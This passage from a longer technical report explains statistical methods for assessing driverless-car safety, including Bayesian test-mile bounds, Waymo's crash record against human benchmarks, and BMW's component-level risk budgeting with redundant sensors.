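The example of the 100 imaginary companies used this prior, with θ first at 10 per cent and then at 90 per cent. The distance needed is the value of n at which the expression equals 0.95. Zhao and colleagues report the results for 10 and 90 per cent, and the other rows follow from their formula. The claim in every row is parity with human drivers, meaning a rate no higher than 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

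| Prior confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death for 95 per cent confidence in parity |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | none |

An assessor who gives the vehicle even odds of meeting its goal needs almost the same distance as in the RAND calculation. A more trusting assessor needs much less, but the last row shows how much of the final confidence comes from that initial trust. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers is already at least 90 per cent sure that it is no worse than they are. The 69 million miles only raise that confidence from 90 to 95 per cent.

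So the result depends on where the 90 per cent comes from, and one possible source is a track record. Littlewood and Strigini judge a development method by the rule used for the pedestrian sensor, which adds one to the successes and two to the attempts, then divides the first by the second. Eight successes in eight attempts would give the next product a 90 per cent chance of success. But no carmaker has such a record. A success here means a vehicle known to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, and by the RAND formula it would take 27.5 billion clean miles to show this for one vehicle.

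Zhao and colleagues look for evidence in the vehicle's design instead. A vehicle may have a simple safety subsystem, free of machine learning, that can stop it when the main software errs. Engineers can verify such a subsystem with conventional methods, and the history of similarly verified systems might support strong confidence in it. Like Koopman's "checker", the subsystem still has to detect pedestrians, so the argument is stronger if it detects obstacles in its own simple way than if it relies on the main network's perception.

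No amount of driving will support a bound below the engineering goal, because the assessor has said only that the vehicle probably meets the goal. For any claimed failure rate below the goal, the worst-case prior puts the good vehicle's rate just above the claimed one, and no clean record can rule that out. Even a claim near the goal can need a very long test. With 90 per cent prior confidence, a claim that the vehicle is 50 times safer than human drivers would need almost 7 billion clean miles. But the method is practical for modest targets. A farm vehicle in a restricted area might have a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, and fewer than 1,000 clean miles would then support a claim of one in 1,000.

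A death during the test changes the worst-case prior. The good vehicle is now at the floor, where a death is extremely unlikely, so the death is strong evidence that the vehicle is a bad one. For the assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence, the total distance under Theorem 1 rises from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, more than three times what the classical formula requires after one death. Much of this increase comes from the very low floor of 10⁻¹⁵. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the total is about 920 million miles. An assessor should therefore choose the floor carefully, although it doesn't affect the result while nobody has died.

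### What an update or a new city costs

Developers who update their software want the miles driven with the old version to count as evidence that the new one is safe. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this case by asking the assessor for one more number, φ, the confidence that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one. The same mathematics applies when the vehicles move from one city to another.

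Suppose that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which was just enough for 95 per cent confidence in parity, and that the assessor is 99 per cent sure that an update did no harm. Their Theorem 2 gives the worst prior consistent with these beliefs, and it has three parts:

- with 89 per cent probability, both versions exactly meet the engineering goal;
- with 10 per cent probability, both are just worse than human drivers;
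- with 1 per cent probability, the old version was almost perfect and the new one is just worse than human drivers.

The old version's clean record is evidence against both versions being bad, but only miles driven with the new version can help rule out the possibility that the update spoiled a nearly perfect vehicle.

The update immediately lowers the guaranteed confidence in parity from 95 to about 94 per cent, and the new version must drive about 19 million clean miles to restore it. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure that the update did no harm, the confidence drops to 74 per cent and the new version must drive about 170 million miles (the figure Zhao and colleagues report; their formula gives 177 million). If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, all the old miles count and the new version needs no more.

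A company might leave six weeks between updates. In that time, 3,000 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover about 76 million miles. That distance is plenty for the assessor who is 99 per cent sure, but less than half of what the one who is 80 per cent sure would need. Small doubts also add up over several updates, so an assessor who is 99 per cent sure that each of ten updates did no harm may be only about 90 per cent sure that none of them did.

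According to Zhao and colleagues, the new version needs 170 million miles, compared with 69 million for the old one, because the assessor started with a weaker claim about it. The assessor had 90 per cent confidence that the old version met a very demanding goal, but has offered only a comparison with the old version for the new one. If the engineers can justify the same 90 per cent confidence in the new version directly, by verifying its safety subsystem again, they can discard the old record and 69 million miles will be enough.

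Under this method, beyond a certain point, extra clean miles with the old version even increase the number of miles the new version needs. The more perfect the old version looks, the more the result depends on the possibility that the update made it worse. Few engineers would reason like this, because they would expect a small change to a nearly perfect vehicle to leave it nearly perfect. But an assessor who wants to use that expectation has to state and defend it as a further assumption.

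Developers might hope to avoid all this by pointing to the fall in disengagements per mile as the technology has matured, a trend that Zhao and colleagues consider useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a vehicle is safe. A disengagement occurs when a human safety driver takes over during supervised testing because the software has failed or seems about to. Safety drivers sometimes take over needlessly, and sometimes miss a danger that happens to pass without consequences. They may also pay less attention as the software improves, which lowers the count without making the vehicle safer. Most importantly, the average can fall even if the latest update, which passengers will ride with, made the software worse.

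### What a coarse record hides

So far this section has treated all failures as the same kind of event. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that this simplification can mislead even an assessor who is trying to be cautious. The paper considers a safety monitor, which is software that checks each manoeuvre the vehicle proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false positive), which could make a car brake hard for no reason, or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative), which could lead to the car hitting a pedestrian. A coarse log records that the monitor failed without recording which type of failure occurred.

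The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails, but after a single failure the difference can be very large. In one of the paper's examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions before it fails once. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to return to 95 per cent confidence. An assessor who has only the coarse log calculates a figure about a thousand times smaller. Both assessors use conservative Bayesian inference and start with the same confidence in the monitor.

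This happens because a worst-case prior has to include the possibility that a good monitor hardly ever raises a false alarm and that nearly all of its rare failures are missed dangers. In that case, a false alarm in the log is very strong evidence that the monitor is not good. An assessor who sees only "one failure" cannot draw that conclusion, because the failure could have been a missed danger.

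In the extreme case, the assessor has set a minimum for the total failure rate but none for each type of failure. The prior then allows for a good monitor that never raises false alarms. One false alarm reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of correct decisions can restore it. This looks like an artefact, since hardly anyone believes that a real monitor is incapable of one type of error. Salako and Muhammad suggest that assessors use the record of comparable systems to justify a small minimum rate for each type. The thousandfold gap is more worrying because the calculation behind it already includes such minimum rates.

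They also note that an assessor who has only a coarse log can repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest confidence. With two failures, for example, there are three combinations to check: two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. This keeps the claim cautious, but the lowest figure may be far below what a detailed log would have supported.

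Better logs would avoid that drawback, although failures can be hard to label. When a monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented one. To tell which, engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and an inaccurate simulation can produce a wrong label.

Salako and Muhammad also examine what happens when the assessor has some doubt that failures are independent, an assumption on which the RAND calculation and Zhao and colleagues' theorms both rely. As clean decisions accumulate, the guaranteed confidence first rises, then levels off and eventually falls towards zero. This is because a very long clean run could also come from an unreliable monitor that has met a long stretch of easy conditions, and this explanation carries more weight in the worst case as the run grows. The more the assessor doubts independence,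 the lower the maximum confidence that clean driving can justify. Their figures are per decision of the monitor, not per mile. To convert them into a rate of deaths or injuries, an engineer would need to know how often the monitor has to act and how often a wrong decision leads to harm.

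## What does the crash record of driverless cars establish?

Driverless cars have now driven some of the distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016. By the end of June 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its crashes in those miles with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

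| Crashes | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer (79 to 85) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer (77 to 85) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer (85 to 99) |

Waymo publishes rates and percentages, from which the crash counts can be calculated to within one or two. The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count of rare, independent events varies by chance, and they don't include any uncertainty in the human figures. On that basis, the record bounds one part of the residual risk. With 95 per cent confidence, the fleet's rate in these areas was below 0.78 injury crashes per million miles.

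The 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes is more fragile, since three more crashes would lower it to 90 per cent. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report describes an incapacitating injury or a death, and it leaves out crashes whose reports it has not obtained.

Several crashes since June may also change the figure. On 16 November a speeding car hit a stationary Waymo in Phoenix, and one driver suffered life-threatening injuries, according to *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* on The Machine Record, a website that logs such incidents. The site also lists crashes with serious or allegedly serious injuries in Los Angeles in July and September and in Atlanta in October. In each case another vehicle hit the Waymo. Human drivers covering about 4 million miles a week, Waymo's pace in mid-2026, would have had about 17 serious crashes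 over the same period. If all four Waymo crashes count as serious, the reduction would be closer to 75 per cent than 95.

### How the human benchmark is built

For injuries, chance is a small part of the uncertainty. The human figure matters more, because nobody records how often people crash in exactly the conditions in which Waymo operates. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who are researchers at Waymo, developed the method in papers for the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They build the benchmark in four steps:

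1. They take police-reported crashes and total mileage from state records for the counties where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. They count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A Waymo car's record is comparable to that of one driver.
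3. They add the injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which a federal study puts at 32 per cent of the total. This multiplies the human rate by about 1.5.
4. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent. The researchers make no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those reductions may be slightly understated. They do not adjust for time of day either, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

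The estimates have changed little as the mileage has grown. The second of the two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues covered 56.7 million miles. In its summary of that paper, Waymo says injury crashes fell by 92 per cent for pedestrians, 82 per cent for cyclists and 96 per cent at intersections. Over almost five times that distance, the figures are now 93, 86 and 96 per cent.

### Checks from outside the company

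The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal reports on crashes of automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents, such as those on private property, left 736 crashes. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a Waymo with no human driver.

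Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles by then. Its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower (95% interval 60 to 75) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the reduction was 81 per cent (68 to 89). The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had two such crashes, its rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

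In San Francisco, the comparison also depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, where the human rate is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71, after corrections for unreported crashes and location. Robotaxis work largely in dense areas, so some adjustment is right, but this is a large one. If we reject both corrections and compare every injury alleged in Waymo's reports with only the human crashes that police recorded, Waymo's injury rate across its cities is still roughly half the human rate.

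Empty cars make the injury comparison more favourable to Waymo. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside, and empty cars were much less likely to be in a crash that injured someone. If all 64 had carried passengers and led to injuries as often as the occupied ones did, the reduction would have been about 74 per cent instead of 81 per cent. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by as much as injuries.

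The study's method is independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and reported its own crashes. Insurance claims are filed by other people. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Against human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

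That advantage is smallest in front-to-rear crashes. Waymo cars had 88 of these among their 183 injury crashes, and those 88 were only 48 per cent fewer than expected. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers. Other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind only 40 per cent less often, and that reduction could be due to chance. Much of the remaining injury risk therefore seems to come from people driving into the back of a Waymo. The counts alone cannot show how often unexpected braking by the Waymo contributed.

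### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, an article on a Texas law firm's website, lists three through August 2026:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. Highways News' *San Francisco* reports that a passenger in another vehicle died.
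- In Tempe, near Phoenix, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then ran over the rider and fled, according to Boing Boing (2025).
- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo.

Early accounts suggest that other drivers were at fault, although Reyes stresses that nobody has established the cause of any of the deaths. The crashes still belong in the count because the figures for human drivers also include those who were hit through no fault of their own.

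The Dallas crash falls outside the 271.3 million miles, which leaves two deaths. Human drivers would have been expected to cause about three at the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. But if Waymo were exactly as dangerous as that, it would still have had a 43 per cent chance of two deaths or fewer. To find a 95 per cent interval, let λ be the number of deaths that the true rate would produce on average over this distance. The upper limit is the λ at which two or fewer deaths would have a probability of only 2.5 per cent, and the lower limit is the λ at which two or more would be equally unlikely:

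e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 7.22

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.24

Dividing this by the distance gives between 0.09 and 2.66 deaths per 100 million miles. The record rules out a death rate more than about 2.4 times the national one, but is consistent with the cars being as safe as human drivers or ten times safer. The EU's indicative criterion of one death in ten million hours, which is 0.4 per 100 million miles at 25 miles per hour, also lies within the interval. Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's best-known calculation, but that calculation allowed no deaths.

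The national figure is the wrong comparison, however, because it counts deaths, while the Waymo figure counts vehicles in fatal crashes. A collision between two cars that kills one person adds one death but two vehicles. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been in six fatal crashes rather than two. Its rate is a third of the human rate, with an interval from 4 to 121 per cent of the human rate. If Waymo were no safer than human drivers, it would have had about a 6 per cent chance of being in two or fewer fatal crashes.

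This suggests, but does not establish, that Waymo is safer, and the human rate may be too high a benchmark for the streets where Waymo drives. In the IIHS sample, more than a third of human crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or more, compared with 6 per cent of Waymo's. If the human rate is nevertheless the right benchmark, the question may be settled soon. If Waymo has only one more fatal crash in the next 130 million miles, about eight months' driving at the mid-2026 pace, the whole interval for its rate will lie just below the human rate.

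Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results support the view that the software would prevent many of the deaths that people cause by speeding or driving drunk. They provide no evidence about new kinds of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

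### Software versions, places and small groups

All of Waymo's totals pool data from different versions of its software. A crash report from January 2026, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, lists version 10 of the company's fifth-generation system, and a July report that Platform Aeronaut also reproduces lists version 11. Waymo argues that pooling is normal in safety research and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Most of the mileage is at least recent. The total stood at 127 million miles in September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), so the fleet drove more than half of the distance in the next nine months.

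Successive data releases also allow a rough check on the newest miles. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives an 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes over the first 220 million miles, up to March 2026. If Waymo drove in similar places and did not revise its earlier data, the reduction over the latest 51 million miles must have been between about 80 and 85 per cent for the figure still to be 82 per cent three months later. Recent updates therefore cannot have made ordinary injury crashes much more common. The check does not work for deaths, because human drivers would be in only about one fatal crash over that distance.

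The record also covers only some places. None of the cities gets much snow, and Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them. Human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes on freeways. Waymo is now expanding beyond what the comparison covers. In August 2026 it opened its service to everyone in Dallas and announced driverless tests on the city's freeways.

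Early results for small groups of road users can be very uncertain. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the estimate was based on only three crashes, and the interval ran from 62 per cent lower to 269 per cent higher. Waymo's larger data set shows a clear reduction, with nine injury crashes involving cyclists compared with 65 expected from its benchmark.

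No comparable figure exists for children. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica. The car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6, and the child had minor injuries, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records show one earlier contact with a child. A fair comparison with human drivers would require knowing how often they have similar contacts.

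The overall average would barely reveal a problem with a rare type of crash, such as those involving children. If children were involved in 1 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes, and Waymo had such crashes at twice the human rate, its overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82 to 80 per cent.

### Disasters and harm without a crash

No crash in the record killed more than one person. But 271.3 million miles without a multiple-death crash shows only, at 95 per cent confidence, that such crashes happen less than once every 90 million miles. If each killed ten people, a rate just under that limit would mean 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the national rate. Few people believe Waymo is that dangerous, but the reasons for doubting it have to come from the vehicle's design and the way the company runs it.

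Crash statistics omit some harm. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that after a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the way of emergency crews. If such a delay led to a death, the crash statistics would not include it. They would also omit a collision between two other vehicles swerving around a stopped Waymo, unless one of them touched it. The human benchmark omits the same kinds of harm, but human drivers can usually move when a firefighter tells them to.

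### Other operators

Waymo's record is no evidence that another company's cars are safe. American operators have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo volunteers enough data to calculate a crash rate. Zoox had ten crashes in the study that a person might have reported to the police, over an unknown distance. Tesla, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as testing driverless vehicles, was not in the comparison. Reyes found Waymo cars in 1,200 of the 1,434 automated-driving crashes reported for June 2025 to July 2026, but this may only be because Waymo drives much more.

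A small operator that published its mileage could still show that its injury-crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Against Waymo's human benchmark, it would need about 800,000 driverless miles without an injury crash to show this with 95 per cent confidence. For serious injuries it would need about 14 million miles without such a crash, and for fatal crashes, using the IIHS data, about 136 million.

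## Can the risk be calculated from the parts of the system?

A company about to release its first driverless car has no crash record from which to calculate the car's risk. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem, since they can't wait for enough reactor accidents to calculate a rate, so they estimate a plant's risk from the failure rates of its parts. BMW did the same for its level 3 system for motorway traffic jams. Werling and colleagues, from BMW, two engineering firms and the Technical University of Munich, describe the method, using illustrative numbers rather than BMW's real data. Their work is the strongest case against the process argument, because BMW had an estimate of the residual risk before any customer used the system.

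### From hazards to a risk budget

BMW first decides how much harm it can accept. Its criterion is a positive risk balance with a safety factor on top: per hour of driving, the system must cause fewer injuries than human drivers, fewer severe or fatal injuries, and fewer deaths. In the example, a billion hours of human driving in comparable conditions lead to 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths. Before the safety factor, the budget for severe or fatal injuries is therefore

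(140 + 10) / 10⁹ hours = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The budget for deaths alone is 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times stricter than the EU's indicative criterion. BMW leaves out collisions that other road users cause and its system cannot prevent, whereas Waymo's published record includes them. The comparison with human drivers is fair only if the human figures leave out the same collisions.

Next, analysts list the hazard scenarios by pairing each traffic situation with a wrong action, such as failing to brake for a stationary car. They ignore for now why the system might act wrongly. Rain makes late braking more likely, for example, but late braking in rain does not need a separate entry. This partly answers the objection that thirty yes-or-no features produce a billion combinations, because many of those features affect only how likely a wrong action is. BMW deals with them later, when it measures the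 sensors.

For a brief situation, they calculate the risk as in the earlier late-braking example, multiplying how often the situation occurs by the probabilities of a wrong action, a collision and an injury. For a lasting situation, such as following a lorry, they start from the share of driving time spent in it and the number of wrong actions per hour.

BMW can make one of three decisions based on the result. It can accept the risk, as it does with falling trees. The analysts assume that one tree falls on a German motorway every five years. A falling tree endangers the car only if it lands between the car and the vehicle ahead, which they expect to happen about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the car never reacts, and one such event in ten causes a severe injury, the risk is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or 0.4 per cent of the budget.

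BMW can also change the product. In another example, the analysts advise against offering automatic lane changes because they would require a failure rate that looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors. A traffic-jam system can exclude lane changes, rain and construction sites, but a city robotaxi is harder to restrict in this way because it has to handle pedestrians.

The third option is to set a safety requirement. Suppose the vehicle ahead steers around a car stopped between two lanes, so that the automated car suddenly has an obstacle in front of it. This happens once in 50 hours. If the system never reacted, every encounter would end in a collision and one in ten would kill someone, causing one death per 500 hours. To reduce this to the 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour that the analysts allow for the scenario, the system may fail to react in at most one of every two million encounters.

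### Three imperfect sensors

Testing the whole car against that requirement would take about two million successful encounters. BMW instead gives the car three separate channels, one using a camera, one radar and one lidar (a laser scanner). The car applies its emergency brakes if at least two channels signal for braking, so a single faulty channel cannot prevent necessary braking or cause unnecessary braking.

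The three sensors from the earlier example show how much testing this saves. They missed 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, so their estimated miss rates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of this is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Each of the first three terms includes the case in which all the sensors miss, so the last term removes the two extra counts. Developers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the car as a black box, so measuring the parts saves 99 per cent of the testing.

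The figure of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is an estimate, but the same data and assumptions also support an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ on the failure probability, with 95 per cent confidence.

Voting also magnifies errors in the inputs, because the calculation multiplies two miss rates, so a tenfold error in each becomes a hundredfold error in the result. For the partially blocked lane, Werling and colleagues use the same three miss counts but print the miss rates as about 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000 instead of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000. At the printed rates, the three channels together would fail about once in nine million encounters, which meets the requirement, but at the correct rates they would fail about once in 91,000, more than 20 times as often as the requirement allows.

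### When sensors fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the sensors fail independently, and Werling and colleagues give examples in which they do not. Radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. Engineers call a shared reason for failure a common cause. To see how much it matters, take an invented figure and suppose that a common cause makes at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian in one of every 10,000 encounters:

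1.1 × 10⁻⁵ + 1 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

The car now fails ten times as often, and the common cause accounts for about 90 per cent of the failures. Eliminating every independent miss would remove only the other 10 per cent. The developers would probably not notice the common cause, because there is a 90 per cent chance that it never occurs in 1,000 test encounters.

Dependence can be harder to notice when no single event blinds both sensors. Suppose that all the misses happen in the most difficult tenth of encounters, perhaps at dusk, and that the sensors fail independently within that tenth. In those encounters, each sensor misses ten times as often as its average, so both miss together about a hundred times as often as the simple calculation would give. Over all encounters, the car again fails about ten times as often as calculated.

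The developers can therefore reduce testing only if they have evidence that the sensors are independent, and the 1,000 encounters provide little. If no two sensors missed the same pedestrian, the developers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that joint misses happen in fewer than 3 of 1,000 encounters. To show by testing that common causes add less than 10⁻⁵, they would need about 300,000 encounters, more than in the black-box test they wanted to avoid.

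Most of the argument that the sensors fail independently has to come from knowledge of the design. BMW uses sensors with different physical principles and trains each channel on separate data. Its developers also split the test results by any common cause they have identified, such as whether the obstacle is stationary, and estimate the miss rates for each group. They keep even a weak influence in the model if it affects several sensors.

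These measures deal with common causes that someone has thought of. For the rest, reliability engineers have general formulas such as the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures also affects all its backups. If the share were 5 per cent and each sensor missed 2 pedestrians in 1,000, common causes would add 10⁻⁴ to the probability that all the sensors miss the same pedestrian, which is the figure in the example above. Werling and colleagues point out that such a share is difficult to estimate when failures are rare.

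### Simulating the blocked lane

Sensors detect an obstacle late more often than they miss it altogether, and a late detection can turn a crash into a slower crash instead of preventing it. BMW therefore simulates each serious scenario in four steps, which Werling and colleagues illustrate with the partially blocked lane:

1. Test drivers re-enact the scenario on a track to find out which conditions affect the distance at which each sensor detects the obstacle. The example considers the obstacle's offset, its angle, the car's own speed and rain.
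2. Analysts fit statistical models to the detection distances. They use data from customers' cars to model how often the conditions occur, including which of them tend to occur together.
3. A computer draws 100,000 random encounters from these models. For each one it works out when the second sensor detects the obstacle, when the brakes take hold and how fast the car is going if it hits.
4. A model based on accident data converts the impact speed and the masses of the two vehicles into a probability of injury.

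The first step is easy to get wrong. In the example's invented data, the obstacle's angle has no effect at low speed but a strong one at high speed. Engineers who change one condition at a time, starting from low speed, miss this effect after 100 runs, but they find it with 96 runs if they test all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each.

In the third step, the impact speed follows from the car's initial speed v, its deceleration a and the distance d that is left when the brakes take hold:

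impact speed = √(v² − 2ad)

At BMW's assumed deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h. If braking starts 15 metres before an obstacle, the car hits it at about 30 km/h. A car braking from 30 km/h at the same point would stop 10 metres short of the obstacle.

The simulation gives an average probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ that an encounter causes a severe or fatal injury. With one encounter every 50 hours, the risk is

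0.02 per hour × 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The budget for all scenarios was 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the risk from this one scenario is more than seven times the entire budget. If the sensors fail independently, complete misses by two of them account for at most a fifth of the risk, even if every such miss leads to a severe injury, and the rest comes from late detection.

To find a remedy, the analysts vary the inputs and see which ones change the risk most, a procedure called sensitivity analysis. The car's own speed has the largest effect, while more accurate braking would hardly help. Each sensor waits for confirming readings before it requests braking, and the developers keep this delay because removing it would cause too many false alarms. They also decide against a lower maximum speed, which would make the system unavailable too often. But in the fleet data, vehicles block the lane because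 the next lane is congested, so the developers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. They set the limit so that the system stays within its total budget.

The calculation shows that the design is too dangerous, which test driving could hardly do. At the simulated rate, a test fleet would drive about 900,000 hours, on average, before the first severe injury.

The simulation's margin of error covers only the chance variation from drawing 100,000 random encounters. Werling and colleagues give the result as 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ ± 0.22 × 10⁻⁶, but if blocked lanes are twice as common as the analysts think, the true risk is twice as high, far outside that interval.

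The shape of the statistical models also matters. In a normal distribution, about one value in 32,000 lies more than four standard deviations below the average. Even if detections that late were ten times as common, 1,000 track runs would probably contain none. A simulation that assumes a normal distribution would then include too few of the worst cases, and drawing more samples from the same model would not correct this.

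### What the sum leaves out

Werling and colleagues acknowledge that no method they know of can guarantee a complete list of hazards. So even if BMW's analysts estimated the risk of every listed scenario perfectly, their total would be a minimum for the system's risk, not a maximum. They use field data to find missing scenarios during development and monitor the cars after release.

Test driving could also bound the risk from dangerous situations that are missing from the list. Suppose a development fleet drives a million hours in the ODD and encounters no such situation. With 95 per cent confidence, these situations then occur less than three times per million hours. If at most one in a hundred of them would cause a severe injury, they add at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour, a fifth of BMW's budget. The fleet would have to drive 20 million hours without a severe injury to show that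 the system meets the whole budget by counting injuries alone.

This shortcut requires engineers to recognise an unlisted danger in the logs even when nothing bad happened, and to justify the figure of one in a hundred. It also works best in a narrow ODD, such as motorway traffic jams, where a fleet might well drive for a long time without encountering anything new. A fleet in a city centre would probably encounter something new sooner.

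The second gap is programming errors, which BMW's final risk figure does not include. BMW's simulation covers parts that run as intended but perform imperfectly. For software faults, BMW relies on the development rules of ISO 26262 because, as Werling and colleagues note, engineers have no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability.

Three channels protect well against a bug in one of them, but all three send their requests to the same voting software. A bug there could disable emergency braking by itself. BMW keeps this software simple and tests every line and branch, which is a good reason to think the missing term is small. This is still a judgement about the quality of the engineering, and nobody has measured the term.

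BMW's estimate may never be strongly tested on the road. Werling and colleagues report that the system is performing within expected norms in customers' cars, but give no injury figures. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reports that BMW introduced the system in 2024 and planned to discontinue it when it updated the 7 Series in 2026. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) confirms that the updated car comes without it. BMW cites weak demand and is continuing development.

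### Testing by scenario

The same kind of sum appears in scenario-based testing, a wider approach in which developers choose traffic situations and try them in simulation, on a track or on the road. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how this approach could produce a risk figure. For every scenario, analysts multiply how often it occurs by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then add up the results across the ODD. The paper recommends linking scenario databases from different organisations, since each covers a limited area.

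Developers often skip the part about frequency. They run large numbers of difficult scenarios and check that these cover every category on a list. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, object that even full coverage leaves the residual risk unknown. Without an estimate of that risk, developers also have no good rule for when to stop testing. To get one, they need to weight the results:

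θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

Here θ is the probability that the car fails in a random encounter, θ₁ is its failure probability in the first category of scenario, and w₁ is the share of real encounters in that category. For example, if a tenth of all encounters are cut-ins and the car fails in one of every 100 cut-ins, cut-in failures will occur in one of every 1,000 encounters. If the car also fails half the time when a ladder is lying in the road, but only one encounter in ten million involves a ladder, this adds one failure per 20 million encounters. A score that weighted both categories equally would make the ladder look like the bigger problem.

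Difficult scenarios are not always better than ordinary driving for finding faults, either. The table uses the paper's formulas and some invented figures to compare 10,000 random encounters with 10,000 tests that a developer spreads evenly over 100 categories. Each fault affects a single category.

| Share of real encounters in the category | How often the car fails there | Chance that random encounters reveal the fault | Chance that category tests reveal it |
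|---|---|---|---|
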